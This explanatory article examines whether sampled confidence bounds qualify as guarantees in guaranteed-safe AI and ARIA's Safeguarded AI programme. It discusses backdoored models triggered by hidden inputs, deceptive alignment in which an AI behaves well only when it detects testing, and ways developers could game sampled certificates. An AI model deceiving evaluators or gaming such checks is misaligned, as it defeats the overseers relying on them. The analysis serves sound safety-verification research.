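# Whether sampled confidence bounds count as safety guarantees in guaranteed-safe AI proposals

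## Proofs, simulations and confidence levels

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of proposals for building AI systems that come with a quantitative safety guarantee. Supporters compare this to the rigorous certification that aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices must pass before use. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper whose seventeen authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, gave the family its name. The approach it describes needs three components. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification states mathematically which outcomes are acceptable, often with a maximum permitted probability of harm. The verifier establishes whether the system meets the specification in the world model.

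Dalrymple and colleagues allow the verifier to output a proof certificate (a record of a proof that a small, trusted program can check), a probabilistic bound, an asymptotic guarantee or some comparable assurance. That list can cover two quite different statements. Let p be the failure probability, the true but unknown chance that one run of the system violates the specification, and let ε be the highest value the specification permits. A verifier might establish that p is at most ε. Or it might run the model many times at random, count the failures, and report ε as an upper limit on p, using a method whose limit falls below p in at most a fraction δ of test campaigns.

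A proof that p is at most ε establishes that bound for the system as modeled, whereas a confidence level of 1 − δ means that, across many repeated simulation campaigns, the method gives correct limits at least that often. The limit from any particular campaign may be wrong, and the result gives no way to tell. It is harder still to say what the level means for a catastrophe that can happen only once. Both the proof and the confidence level apply only to the world model, so if the model misdescribes the world, even a flawless proof and a flawless simulation campaign are both wrong about it.

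### One agent, checked both ways

Suppose an agent acts for 100 steps. Each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm, whatever happened before, and the specification allows at most a 0.01 chance of harm over the whole run.

Exact probabilistic model checking computes p from the structure of the model. The states here are "unharmed after i steps", for i from 0 to 100, and "harm". Let x(i) be the probability of eventually reaching harm from state i. No steps remain after the 100th, so x(100) = 0. For every earlier state, x(i) = 0.0001 + 0.9999 · x(i + 1), because the next step either causes harm, with probability 0.0001, or leaves the agent unharmed in state i + 1. Working backwards from 100 gives x(99) = 0.0001, x(98) = 0.00019999 and finally x(0) = 0.00995, which matches the formula 1 − 0.9999^100. The agent meets the specification with about 0.00005 to spare.

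A cruder argument reaches the limit with hardly any calculation. The chance that at least one of 100 events occurs cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances, which here is 100 × 0.0001 = 0.01. This is a sound bound, an upper limit on p that is certain to hold in the model. It would hold even if the steps influenced one another, provided the overall chance at each step stayed at 1 in 10,000.

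Exact checking is less straightforward for larger models. A common technique repeats the backward update until the values almost stop changing. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025) note in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* that this stopping criterion was found to allow arbitrarily wrong results. Later algorithms fixed this in many settings. "Exact" therefore means accurate to within a known numerical error, and only in tools that control that error.

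Statistical model checking estimates the same agent's probability of harm, p, by simulation. Each independent run draws a random number for each step and records whether harm occurred within the 100 steps. After n runs, the observed harm rate varies around the true value of 0.00995 with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), or about 0.0993/√n. To conclude with 95% confidence that p is below 0.01, the tester needs an observed rate roughly 1.645 standard errors below 0.01. The true value is only 0.0000493 below that limit, so √n has to reach about 3,300 and n about 11 million. Even then the test has only an even chance of success, because the observed rate is as likely to land above the true value as below it. A 95% chance of success takes about 44 million runs. At one second a run, 11 million runs take four months of processor time, whereas adding 100 small numbers had already shown that p is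 below 0.01.

The test needs so many runs because the margin is narrow. If the specification had allowed 0.02, then 600 runs would be enough more often than not. The tester would expect about six harmful runs, and six or fewer would put the 95% limit below 0.02.

### What a clean record is worth

Testers of safety-critical systems usually hope to see no failures at all, and then the arithmetic becomes very simple. Suppose that p is in fact larger than ε. A single run passes with a probability below 1 − ε, so n independent runs all pass with a probability below (1 − ε)^n. The tester picks n large enough to push this down to δ:

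(1 − ε)^n ≤ δ, which gives n ≥ ln(δ) / ln(1 − ε).

After that many clean runs, the tester can report with confidence 1 − δ that p is at most ε, because a system with p above ε would produce that many clean runs in at most a fraction δ of test campaigns. For small ε, the number of runs needed is close to ln(1/δ)/ε, or about 3/ε at 95% confidence and 4.6/ε at 99%.

| Limit on p (ε) | Clean runs for 95% confidence | Clean runs for 99% confidence | Processor time for the 95% figure at one second a run |
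|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-3 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 50 minutes |
| 10^-6 | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 | 35 days |
| 10^-9 | about 2.996 billion | about 4.605 billion | 95 years |

A thousand runs without a failure give only 63% confidence that a system's failure rate is below one in a thousand. A system with a failure rate of exactly one in a thousand would still complete a thousand runs without a failure 37% of the time.

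The error rate δ enters the formula through a logarithm, so moving it from 0.05 to one in a billion multiplies the runs by only about 7. For ε = 10^-3 that means 20,713 runs, which take less than six hours at a second each. Dividing the limit ε by 1,000 multiplies the runs by 1,000. A developer who wants an impressive number will therefore find it much easier to raise the confidence than to lower the limit, so a reader should look at the limit first. Even with 99.9999999% confidence that p is at most 0.001, the system could still do harm once in every thousand uses.

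The zero-failure rule also rejects systems that should pass. For ε = 0.01 at 95% confidence, it requires 299 clean runs. The exact calculation proved that the 100-step agent meets the 0.01 limit, but the agent would complete 299 runs without harm only about 5% of the time. The rule bounds the chance of accepting a bad system, but not the chance of rejecting a good one whose risk is close to the limit.

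Some papers call this kind of result verification. *SMC-ES* (2026), a paper on training controllers automatically, has "formally verified control policies" in its subtitle. Its verification step rests on a theorem about an algorithm that searches for counterexamples by Monte Carlo sampling (random simulation). The algorithm always terminates, and any counterexample it returns is genuine. If it returns none, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the probability p of a violation is at most ε. This second result is a sampled confidence bound, an upper limit on p that comes from random runs and has a stated error rate.

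### When some runs fail

When the record contains failures, the tester needs a more general method. The standard one is the Clopper-Pearson interval, which dates from 1934. Its upper limit is the value of p at which the probability of seeing no more failures than the campaign produced equals δ. *Confidence-based Reasoning in Stochastic Constraint Programming* (2011) sets out the one-sided form. With no failures, the calculation reduces to the zero-failure rule, (1 − p)^n = δ. A two-sided interval adds a lower limit, calculated from the probability of seeing at least as many failures as the campaign produced, and uses δ/2 for each limit.

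Statisticians often call this interval "exact", but *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) calls that label slightly misleading. For many values of p, the interval contains the true value more often than the stated level, and it never does so less often. The probability that a method's interval contains the true value is called its coverage, and a trustworthy method needs coverage of at least 1 − δ for every possible p.

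The main alternative is an inequality that Okamoto proved in 1959 for proportions and Hoeffding later generalised. The chance that the observed rate exceeds the true one by h or more is at most e^(−2nh²). Applying this on both sides with δ/2 each gives the number of runs for an estimate that is accurate to within ±h:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2h²).

Two inequality signs in this derivation are reversed in the 2025 conference proceedings; Budde and colleagues corrected them in the extended version of their paper. For h = 0.01 at 95% confidence, the formula gives 18,445 runs. Clopper-Pearson needs 9,701 in its worst case, where half of all runs fail.

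The Okamoto-Hoeffding formula requires a number of runs proportional to 1/h², so two-sided estimates of tiny probabilities need a great many runs. Accuracy to within one in a million takes about 1.8 trillion runs, while an upper limit of one in a million takes 3 million clean runs. The formula does not use the value of p, so it has to allow for p = 1/2, where results vary most. For the 100-step agent and its margin of 0.0000493, it gives about 760 million runs, though 11 million can be enough.

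The same waste occurs with small samples. Meggendorfer and colleagues consider five throws of a die in which a particular face never appears. At 90% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality puts that face's probability between 0 and 0.55, and Clopper-Pearson lowers the upper bound to 0.45.

No choice of formula removes the error rate. Meggendorfer and colleagues observe that even if a die shows the same face a million times in a row, there is still a tiny chance that it is fair. They conclude that sampling cannot give any non-trivial hard guarantee.

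### Why anyone samples

Exact checking has to account for every state the model can reach, and the number of states multiplies with each added component, a problem called state explosion. Twenty components with ten conditions each have 10^20 combinations. *Cross-entropy optimisation of importance sampling parameters for statistical model checking* (2012) argues that state explosion is unlikely ever to be solved for all systems, and that simulation may be the only feasible way to get numerical results for many complex ones. Compression techniques help, and some verification methods have handled more than 10^20 states, but they depend on regularities that large industrial systems often lack.

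A simulation holds only the current state in memory. The formulas above also contain no term for the size of the model, so 2,995 clean runs support the limit 10^-3 whether the model has 102 states or 10^20. A bigger model makes each run slower but does not change the number of runs needed. In *Statistical Model Checking*, an early overview of the field, Legay and Delahaye (2010) list efficiency, uniformity and simplicity as the advantages over the numerical approach. *Distributed Parametric and Statistical Model Checking* (2011) describes the technique as a compromise between testing and formal verification.

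Recent papers also give up exactness for scalability. *Probabilistic Verification for Modular Network-on-Chip Systems* (2025), a study of the communication networks inside computer chips, relies mainly on statistical checking, citing scalability, although the same software package includes exhaustive tools. It also warns that models with rare events may need hundreds of thousands of runs. *PAC Approximation and DIRECT Optimization for Parametric Markov Models* (2026) uses statistical estimates instead of calls to the exact checkers Storm and PRISM, which require a great deal of computation on larger models. *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (2026) applies the statistical checker MultiVeStA to a version of Schelling's classic simulation in which one agent hands part of its decision to a large language model. Nobody could write down that agent's transition probabilities state by state, but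 the checker only needs to run the simulation and observe it.

The price of this reach, apart from the error rate, is a set of assumptions.

The runs have to be independent, because the derivation multiplies their probabilities. In a simulation, a good random-number generator ensures this. If a tester builds 3,000 runs from 30 starting situations with 100 small variations on each, they may provide little more evidence than 30 independent runs.

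The model has to be fully probabilistic. Many models contain choices with no probability attached, such as what an attacker does next, and a simulator must resolve them. In their experiments, Budde and colleagues resolved such choices uniformly at random, which can make a safety claim badly wrong. If an intruder makes twenty yes-or-no choices and exactly one sequence leads to harm, a simulator that tosses a coin for each choice produces that sequence about once in a million runs. A campaign of 2,995 runs will almost certainly record no harm and give an upper limit of 10^-3 on its probability. But an intruder who knows the sequence does harm every time, and an exact checker, which can search for the worst choices, would find p = 1. Some sampling methods also search for harmful strategies, but Meggendorfer and colleagues point out that one such approach comes close to the optimum only when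 near-optimal strategies are common.

This assumption is a particular problem for guaranteed-safe AI. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling human behaviour as a set of possibilities, without assigning them probabilities, and requiring the verifier to check the specification against every one, which plain sampling cannot do.

The horizon has to be bounded. After a run of 100 steps, the tester knows whether harm occurred. If the specification concerns harm at any time, the simulator has to detect when a run has entered a region where harm is no longer possible. In general, this requires storing the states already visited, so simulation loses its memory advantage.

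Outcomes must also be bounded when the quantity of interest is average damage instead of the probability of harm. Budde and colleagues give a model in which a loss of 1,000 occurs with probability 1/1,000, so the average loss is 1. The textbook 95% interval from 500 runs contained the true average in only about 39% of trials, because in the other 61% the loss never occurred and every run recorded zero.

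Finally, the tester has to fix the stopping rule in advance. If a system's failure probability is just above 10^-3, each 2,995-run campaign has a 5% chance of finishing without a failure. A team that restarts the campaign after every failure therefore has a 64% chance of getting a "95% confidence" certificate within twenty attempts.

### Tools that err more often than they claim

Much of the existing software goes wrong on that last assumption and on the choice of interval. Budde and colleagues surveyed the default methods of all the current statistical model checkers they knew of. They call a statistical method sound if its coverage reaches the stated level for every value of p. This is weaker than soundness for a bound, because a sound bound cannot be wrong in the model, while a sound statistical method can be wrong, but no more often than its stated confidence level allows. For probabilities,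 5 of 8 tools used a sound method when the tester fixes the number of runs, and 2 of 10 did when the tester fixes the precision and the tool decides when to stop.

| Tool | Number of runs fixed | Precision fixed |
|---|---|---|
| C-SMC | Okamoto (sound) | not available |
| Cosmos | Clopper-Pearson (sound) | Chow-Robbins |
| FIG | Wilson, uncorrected | repeated Student's t |
| Hypeg | not available | repeated Student's t |
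| modes, before the survey | Okamoto (sound) | Chen (no full proof) |
| MultiVeStA | not available | Chow-Robbins |
| Plasma Lab | Okamoto (sound) | Okamoto (sound) |
| PRISM | Student's t | repeated Student's t |
| SBIP | normal interval | Okamoto (sound) |
| SMC Storm | not available | Chen (no full proof) |
| Uppaal SMC | Clopper-Pearson (sound) | repeated Clopper-Pearson |

The entries come from the tools' own papers. For FIG, modes, Plasma Lab, PRISM and Uppaal SMC, the survey also draws on either trials of a current version or its documentation. MultiVeStA's entry rests only on an older tool paper, so the default may have changed since.

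The normal interval, also known as the Wald interval, and Student's t rely on the normal distribution, which describes averages well when samples are large and p is not close to 0 or 1. Safety work usually deals with p close to 0. The width of the Wald interval is proportional to √(r(1 − r)), where r is the observed failure rate, so the width is zero when no failures are observed. Ten runs without a failure would therefore imply that p is exactly 0, at any confidence level. The uncorrected Wilson interval avoids this problem, but it reaches its stated confidence level only on average over all values of p, so it can fall short for a particular system.

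Under the Chow-Robbins stopping rule, the tool recomputes the Wald interval after every run and stops once it is narrow enough. The error rate approaches the stated one as the required precision gets finer, but at any actual precision it can be higher. Recomputing a Clopper-Pearson interval after every run does not fix this, because the interval's width depends on the observed rate, so the tool tends to stop when that rate happens to look extreme. *Automatic Verification of LLVM Code* (2020), which describes a checker for compiled programs, uses this scheme and draws samples until the Clopper-Pearson interval has the desired width. One sample output is the interval from 0.285738 to 0.295738, exactly 0.01 wide.

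Budde and colleagues repeated the analysis of 44 benchmark cases 5,000 times each at a claimed confidence level of 95%. These tests concerned expected costs and rewards, so they do not measure the error for failure probabilities. The normal interval's coverage was below 95% by a statistically significant amount in 10 cases, and was 90.8% in the worst. Chow-Robbins fell short in 16 cases, and in the worst its interval contained the true value only 72.3% of the time, an error rate of 28% instead of 5%. Average coverage was close to 95%, at 94.6% for the normal interval and 93.7% for Chow-Robbins, which may be why the problem attracted so little attention. A safety claim can't rely on these averages, because the system under test may be the worst case.

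These problems are easy to fix. For probabilities, Budde and colleagues recommend Clopper-Pearson, with the number of runs computed beforehand from the worst case when the user specifies a precision. A two-stage version saves some runs by using part of δ to get a rough estimate of p, which then sets the number of runs in the main stage. For averages with known bounds, they recommend the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality when the number of runs is fixed and Hoeffding's inequality when the precision is fixed. They built these methods into modes, where they are now the defaults. To decide only whether p lies above or below a threshold, a tester can use the sequential probability ratio test, which permits stopping early. It needs a margin around the threshold within which a wrong answer does not count as an error, and for the 100-step agent that margin would have to be narrower than 0.00005.

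Meggendorfer and colleagues included a corrected form of the Wilson interval in a theorem about methods with full coverage, and the first version of Budde and colleagues' paper, circulated in 2024, also recommended it. The published version reclassified it as unsound because its coverage is insufficient at high confidence levels when p is close to 0 or 1. Anyone certifying a dangerous system would be working in that range.

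## How the guaranteed-safe AI framework and the UK's Safeguarded AI programme rank sampled evidence

Even a sound statistical method gives a wrong limit in up to a fraction δ of test campaigns. Whether guaranteed-safe AI can accept such a limit depends on what its proponents mean by a guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues explain what they mean in a definition, a formal appendix and a scale of verifiers, which are not equally strict. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder, has committed £59 million to a similar programme called Safeguarded AI. ARIA has changed its position on sampled evidence twice since 2024.

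### What the definition admits

Definition 3.1 sets a condition for each of the three components. The specification must encode society's limits on risk, ideally set by collective deliberation. The world model must cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, include more possibilities than will actually occur. The verifier must provide a quantitative guarantee, and the list of accepted forms ends with the open-ended phrase "other comparable assurance".

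The text before the definition is more specific about what counts as a guarantee. It may be a formal proof that the system meets its specification for all inputs, or a "reliable and sound upper bound" on the probability of a violation. Where nobody can find a proof or define harm formally, it may also be an estimated upper bound that converges as computing resources grow.

A sampled confidence bound fits none of these exactly. It is not sound, because it can fall below p. But its error rate holds after a finite number of runs, whereas an estimate that merely converges can be off by any amount when someone relies on it. Anyone who accepts the converging estimate therefore has little reason to reject the sampled bound. The paper's abstract is narrower and mentions only one verifier output, an auditable proof certificate.

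Appendix B restates the definition in symbols. A policy π chooses actions based on past observations and actions. A world model m takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and observation. The specification ψ assigns each pair of policy and world model a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability of harm. The verifier V is an algorithm that "computes or estimates" ψ(π, m) and returns a set of values between 0 and 1. Together, the four form a guaranteed safe AI system if V(π, m) lies in some permissible set.

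A footnote allows V to be probabilistic, with a random vector as an additional input. Statistical model checking fits this description, since the random vector can supply the numbers that drive the simulated runs. The 100-step agent meets the limit of 0.01, but it passes the test requiring 299 clean runs for only about 5% of random vectors. An agent with a failure probability of 0.02 exceeds the limit, but it still passes for about one vector in 420. Under the formal definition, the same agent, model and specification can therefore form a guaranteed safe AI system with one random vector and not with another.

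The appendix does not specify how often the verifier's set must contain the true value. It does require verifiers that run indefinitely and keep improving their estimates to output nested sets. As printed, the condition places the earlier set inside the later one, so the sets grow. Since the estimates are supposed to become more accurate, the later set should presumably lie inside the earlier one.

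Ordinary sampled limits do not shrink steadily either. After 299 clean runs, the 95% upper limit is just under 0.01, and one failure on the 300th run raises it to 0.0157. A tester who reports the lowest limit so far will be wrong too often because, like a team that restarts a failed campaign, the tester gets several chances at a favourable result. The tester can correct for this by dividing δ between successive looks at the data, with half for the first look, a quarter for the second and so on. All the limits, including the lowest, are then correct together in at least a fraction 1 − δ of campaigns. This takes relatively few extra runs, because the number of runs needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ.

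### Eleven levels of verifier

The paper also places verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10, according to the strength of the guarantee.

| Level | What the verifier does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gives no quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Runs ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Runs a standard set of tests, so that outsiders can audit the results and compare systems |
| 3 | Fills in test templates at random to cover more situations |
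| 4 | Uses black-box fuzzing: an automated tool chooses new inputs in response to the system's behaviour and tries to fool it |
| 5 | Uses white-box fuzzing: the tool also examines the system's internal states to find untested behaviour |
| 6 | Uses probabilistic inference that would cover every possible input if it ran forever |
| 7 | Combines this eventual coverage with white-box fuzzing, for instance by trying the most worrying areas first |
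| 8 | Adds a formula for how much it has covered after a finite time, and so how much is left |
| 9 | Establishes a sound bound on the probability of failure, which is 0 in the case of a full proof |
| 10 | Does the same with a proof short enough for people to read, understand and check |

Dalrymple and colleagues say that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8, 9 or 10. They consider level 9 enough for a machine-checkable formal proof, because people then need to understand only the checker, which can be a few hundred lines of code.

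The scale does not name statistical model checking, which fits most naturally at level 8. The distinguishing feature of that level is that the verifier can stop after a finite time with a known bound on what it may have missed. The zero-failure formula gives such a bound.

However, level 8 also includes the requirements of level 7, which plain sampling does not meet because it does no fuzzing. It does not examine the system's internal states or steer runs towards failures. The paper also describes level 8 as measuring coverage of the state space, which a sampled bound does not measure. In a model with 10^20 states, the 2,995 failure-free runs behind a limit of 0.001 visit at most about 300,000 states at 100 steps a run, or three in every 10^15. The sampled bound limits the probability of failure, and it is useful because the unvisited states may almost never occur.

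A sceptic could therefore put sampling at level 3, since a simulator that draws starting conditions at random does much the same as a tester who fills in a template at random. The scale seems to combine how hard the verifier looks for failures (levels 3, 4, 5 and 7) with what can be inferred about the failures it has not found (levels 6, 8 and 9). Plain sampling does poorly on the first and well on the second. The paper's requirement for strong guarantees concerns the second, so level 8 is the fairer placement, provided that "covered" refers to probability.

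There is also a case for level 9. A tester can easily reduce the error rate δ to one in a billion. A proof checker is itself a program running on a computer, and the chance of an undetected fault in it may well be higher than that. But δ has its stated value only if the random numbers are independent of the system under test and the tester reports every campaign. A proof depends on neither condition, and anybody can check it again and get the same answer.

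Another argument for level 9 uses a bound on a different quantity. Suppose the tester releases a system for a single use only if all n runs pass. The chance that a system passes and then does harm is p(1 − p)^n, which is largest when p = 1/(n + 1). For n = 299, the maximum is about 0.0012. This bound is sound because it holds for every p and involves no δ. However, it covers testing and release together, before the test result is known. Once a system has passed, its chance of doing harm is p, and passing rules out no value of p below 1. Level 9 requires a limit on p itself, which no finite number of clean runs provides.

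Sound and sampled bounds also rest on different kinds of theorem. The theorem behind a sound bound is about the AI system in its world model, while the theorem behind a sampled bound is about the sampling method and is the same whatever system is tested.

### Which objections to testing survive inside a model

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that experimental tests alone cannot justify enough confidence in a dangerous AI system. Some of their objections no longer hold when the tests are random runs inside a world model, but others still do.

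Their first objection is that testers miss things. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT's underlying model for several months, but users found ways round its safety precautions within a day of release. Red-teaming, in which skilled people try to provoke unsafe behaviour, can uncover failures but does not quantify the ones it misses. Random sampling does, so it partly meets the objection.

Sampled evidence doesn't help against people who deliberately search for failures. The paper's extreme example is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers and that can be cryptographically hard to detect. Random runs would almost never contain the trigger, but an attacker who knows it would succeed every time.

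Exact checking offers no protection if it also assumes that inputs are drawn at random, because it would then compute only the tiny chance of drawing the trigger. The verifier has to bound the worst case over every input that could be chosen. A sampling verifier passes the system, but a sound verifier that bounds the worst case and cannot rule out the trigger issues no certificate, so the system stays out of use.

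The paper's objection to unrepresentative tests applies differently to sampling within a world model. Any empirical evaluation assumes that test inputs resemble those in deployment, and this assumption weakens over long periods, especially because powerful AI is likely to create unprecedented situations. In a world model, the distribution of inputs is explicit, so others can challenge it. If it is wrong, that is a model error, which undermines a proof as much as it does a sampled bound. Dalrymple and colleagues respond that the model should include uncertainty about itself. If that uncertainty is expressed as a set of possibilities without probabilities, plain sampling is again not enough.

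Deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves well only when it recognises that it is being tested, is harder to classify. Such a system might notice, for example, that simulated camera images are cleaner than real ones. Sampling and exact calculation would then both correctly give a low failure probability in the simulator. A verifier that covered every possible image would catch the bad behaviour, provided its model treats the real images as possible. The result again depends on whether the verifier covers all possibilities or only a fixed distribution. Most sampled bounds rely on a fixed distribution, as do some exact results.

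Dalrymple and colleagues respond to these objections by proposing a model-based approach, and sampling inside a world model is one such approach. They also accept that a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, may combine empirical and theoretical arguments. They point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports modelling over trial and error, but it is little help in deciding whether engineers should then prove things about their models or simulate them.

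### ARIA goes beyond sound bounds

ARIA's programme started from proofs. *Safeguarded AI*, a call for theoretical research dated 11 April 2024, sought a mathematical language for world models, specifications and proof certificates. It defined correctness as a bound on the probability of harm that holds for every model in a class. Its list of certificates the language might support ranged from the logs of automated constraint solvers to proofs by induction, but did not include sampled evidence.

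Later that year, Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, version 1.1 of the programme thesis, extended the machine-learning part of the programme "beyond sound bounds". David Dalrymple, the programme's director at the time, is also the first author of the guaranteed-safe AI paper, and he used its scale to describe the change. The programme would now accept levels 7 to 9, including estimates with "merely asymptotic correctness guarantees" if they incorporated adversarial training. The lowest of these, level 7, is one level below the paper's minimum for strong guarantees.

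He explained that ARIA had added an objective for AI systems that estimate conditional probabilities with respect to a world model because the programme would otherwise have left out approaches that ARIA wanted to explore. The thesis also notes that exact reasoning may be intractable and that neural networks can approximate it efficiently. These are good reasons to fund research at level 7, but they do not show that level 7 is enough for deployment. Even so, the thesis counts all three levels as ways to verify that an action or plan is safe.

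In Dalrymple's examples, level 7 combines approximate reasoning with an adversarial search for the worst way the model's open choices could turn out. Level 8 uses amortised inference, training a neural network in advance to answer probability questions about the model, with practical convergence bounds that hold after a finite amount of computation. Level 9 computes a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation and backs it with some form of proof certificate. He mentions neither fuzzing nor the share of states visited when describing level 8, which supports placing sampled confidence bounds there.

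On that reading, version 1.1 accepts both sampled bounds and evidence that is weaker in an important respect. A level 7 verifier can look for a clever intruder, which plain sampling cannot do, but if it finds none, it gives no probability that it missed one. The Chow-Robbins rule, whose error rate is correct only in the limit, performed poorly in benchmarks, which is a reason to be cautious about relying on asymptotic guarantees in practice.

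In the same thesis, Dalrymple criticises AI evaluations that rest on sampling. The tester has a finite set of questions, draws a Monte Carlo sample of the model's answers to each, and approves the model if few enough answers are unsafe. He objects that passing gives very little information about prompts outside the set. Users can also embed a model in larger programs that call it repeatedly, and there are even more possible arrangements than possible prompts. He would prefer a probabilistic guarantee for every member of an infinite family of starting conditions. His objection is thus to the finite set of questions. Sampling could estimate the chance of harm under any one starting condition, but extending the result to the whole family would require another method.

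### Certificates made of random runs

Version 1.1 also proposes a way to turn sampled evidence into something a stranger can check. The usual idea of a certificate comes from certifying algorithms, which return an answer with enough information for a very simple program to confirm it. This would let people use a powerful AI system they do not trust to search for proofs, because they would need to trust only the simple checker. Dalrymple is unsure whether that plan is feasible. In parallel, he proposes "certificates" (his quotation marks) that are traces of a randomised algorithm, meaning records of the random numbers it drew and the steps it took.

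The algorithm must be provably asymptotically correct or "probably approximately correct", a term from learning theory for a method whose answer is close to the truth with at least a stated probability. A sampled confidence bound has the same structure, with ε as the limit and δ as the error rate. Checking the certificate means confirming that the trace is valid and that its random numbers match a verifiable random beacon, a public source that regularly publishes unpredictable random numbers.

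The beacon stops a developer from choosing lucky samples. The system with a failure probability of 0.02 passes the 299-run test once in about 420 attempts. Most simulators start from a seed, a number that determines all the random numbers in the simulation. A developer who can choose the seed can try one after another, abandoning each at the first failure. Finding a seed that gives 299 clean runs takes about 21,000 runs on average, or less than six hours at a second a run. The claimed 95% confidence is then worthless, even though every run in the record is genuine and reproducible, because the developer would eventually have found such a seed for almost any system. If the seed has to come from a beacon value published after the developer has fixed everything else, the chance of passing goes back to one in 420.

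The developer has to commit publicly to the system, the world model, the specification, the number of runs, the statistical method and which beacon value will supply the seed, all before that value exists. Publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the files would be enough. Matching the numbers to a beacon does not establish that the commitment came first. If the beacon publishes a value every minute, a developer who has not committed can try each value as it appears and will find a lucky one after about seven hours on average. Somebody also has to keep a register of attempts, because otherwise a developer can change one unimportant parameter after each failure and submit the result as a new system.

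The chance of a false pass also grows with the number of honest submissions. If a hundred developers each submit one system with a failure probability of 0.02, there is a 21% chance that at least one passes, and its certificate will look the same as any other.

An unsound method such as the Wald interval can also produce a valid trace. The beacon does not improve the world model either. Where the model leaves choices to an attacker, coin tosses from a beacon are as likely as any others to miss the one harmful sequence.

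Checking such a trace takes more work and more trust than checking a proof. A full check repeats the simulation, so it takes about as much processor time as producing the trace did, though many machines can share the work. The person checking also has to trust the code that runs the world model and the neural network, which is much more complex than the simple checker in Dalrymple's definition of a certificate.

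The traces would still serve one of the purposes that "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" sets for proofs. The paper suggests that parties who hardly trust one another, such as rival states, could verify each other's AI systems, and it compares this to inspections under nuclear treaties. A sampled bound without a beacon is useless for that purpose because the other side cannot know how many campaigns came before it.

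### Back towards proof

Sampled and asymptotic evidence remained part of the programme for about another year. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), a call for machine-learning proposals dated 2 April 2025, named two possible ways to verify that an action or plan is safe. The first was a proof certificate checked by a formally verified program, and the second was amortised inference with guarantees that are asymptotic in computing resources. Because the world model is uncertain, the verifier might estimate a bound on the probability of a violation and reject any plan whose bound exceeded a threshold. ARIA planned to award £18 million to a single non-profit organisation for this work.

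ARIA stopped the selection without making the award, as Dalrymple explained in its *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview dated 28 November. He had thought it more likely than not that no team would succeed. Frontier models had also improved faster than he expected, and he now thought many capabilities the team was supposed to develop would soon arrive anyway. The money would go to the toolkit for writing models and checking proofs. His leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall.

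These reasons do not concern the quality of sampled evidence, but ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that had accepted it. The remaining work centred on proof. In the interview, Dalrymple described AI systems writing code with a proof that a "trusted kernel" (a small proof-checking program) can verify. He argued that an AI system would find it much harder to cheat such a checker, because it must prove its code correct in all cases, not only in the test cases.

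Version 2.0 of the *Safeguarded AI* thesis, written by Nora Ammann in May 2026, completed the change. Ammann, another author of the guaranteed-safe AI paper, had by then become programme director. She added a second reason for the new course, that international agreement on verifying powerful AI systems before deployment had become less likely. Her thesis defines certificates as the evidence that a system meets its specifications and lists two groups. Classical certificates include barrier functions, abstract interpretation, branch-and-bound and the logs of constraint solvers. Neural certificates are reach-avoid supermartingales and control barrier functions. Randomised traces, probably approximately correct certificates and the verifier levels do not appear. The thesis does not forbid sampled evidence, but it no longer counts such evidence as a certificate.

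Probability itself remains, since a specification may still set an upper limit on the chance of harm. A supermartingale, a quantity whose expected value never rises, can establish such a limit without sampling. The 100-step agent has a simple one. Give the state "unharmed after i steps" the score (100 − i) × 0.0001, and give "harm" the score 1. From an unharmed state, the expected score after the next step is

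0.0001 × 1 + 0.9999 × (99 − i) × 0.0001,

which is never more than the present score. The agent starts with a score of 0.01. Scores are never negative, so if the chance of reaching harm were above 0.01, the expected score would have to rise above 0.01 as well, and it cannot. The chance of harm is therefore at most 0.01. To confirm this, a checker tests one inequality for each of the 100 steps.

Realistic systems have far too many states for anyone to write the scores by hand, so researchers train a neural network to supply them. Ammann considers this promising for systems such as a neural network that controls a power grid, where a conventional proof may be infeasible. Finding a certificate is hard, but checking it takes much less computation. The result is sound only if the checker establishes the inequality for every state, for instance by dividing the state space into regions and bounding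 the network's output in each. If the checker tests the inequality only at randomly chosen states, the result is a sampled confidence bound, even if the network is called a certificate.

ARIA funds both certificate theory and applied probabilistic checking. Its listed projects include Mirco Giacobbe's work at the University of Birmingham on supermartingale certificates for temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* describes a project led by Nobuko Yoshida and Dave Parker that will use the model checker PRISM to provide "formal, quantitative guarantees" for AI in business processes. PRISM can calculate probabilities exactly or estimate them by simulation, and the announcement does not specify which method the guarantees will use.

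## The DNA synthesiser example: must a guarantee be absolute?

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argued for proof in *Provably safe systems*, eight months before the guaranteed-safe AI paper, which they also co-wrote. One of their examples is the DNA synthesiser, a machine that builds DNA molecules from a sequence of letters. They describe terrorists who use an advanced AI system to design a virus and then hire a laboratory to make its DNA. Under their proposal, the synthesiser would not run without a proof of safety, and secure hardware would check each order against a formal rule first. Nouri and Chyba had earlier suggested building screening software into synthesisers to stop people from illicitly making toxins or pathogen genomes.

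### Why Tegmark and Omohundro want a proof

Tegmark and Omohundro start from Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement true in all models of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. A computer has a finite number of states, so if there is no proof that the synthesiser always refuses dangerous orders, some dangerous order must get past it. A sufficiently capable AI system may well find that order, and a malicious one will use it. Tegmark and Omohundro add that beliefs and evidence are poor substitutes for proof, because an adversary can manipulate both.

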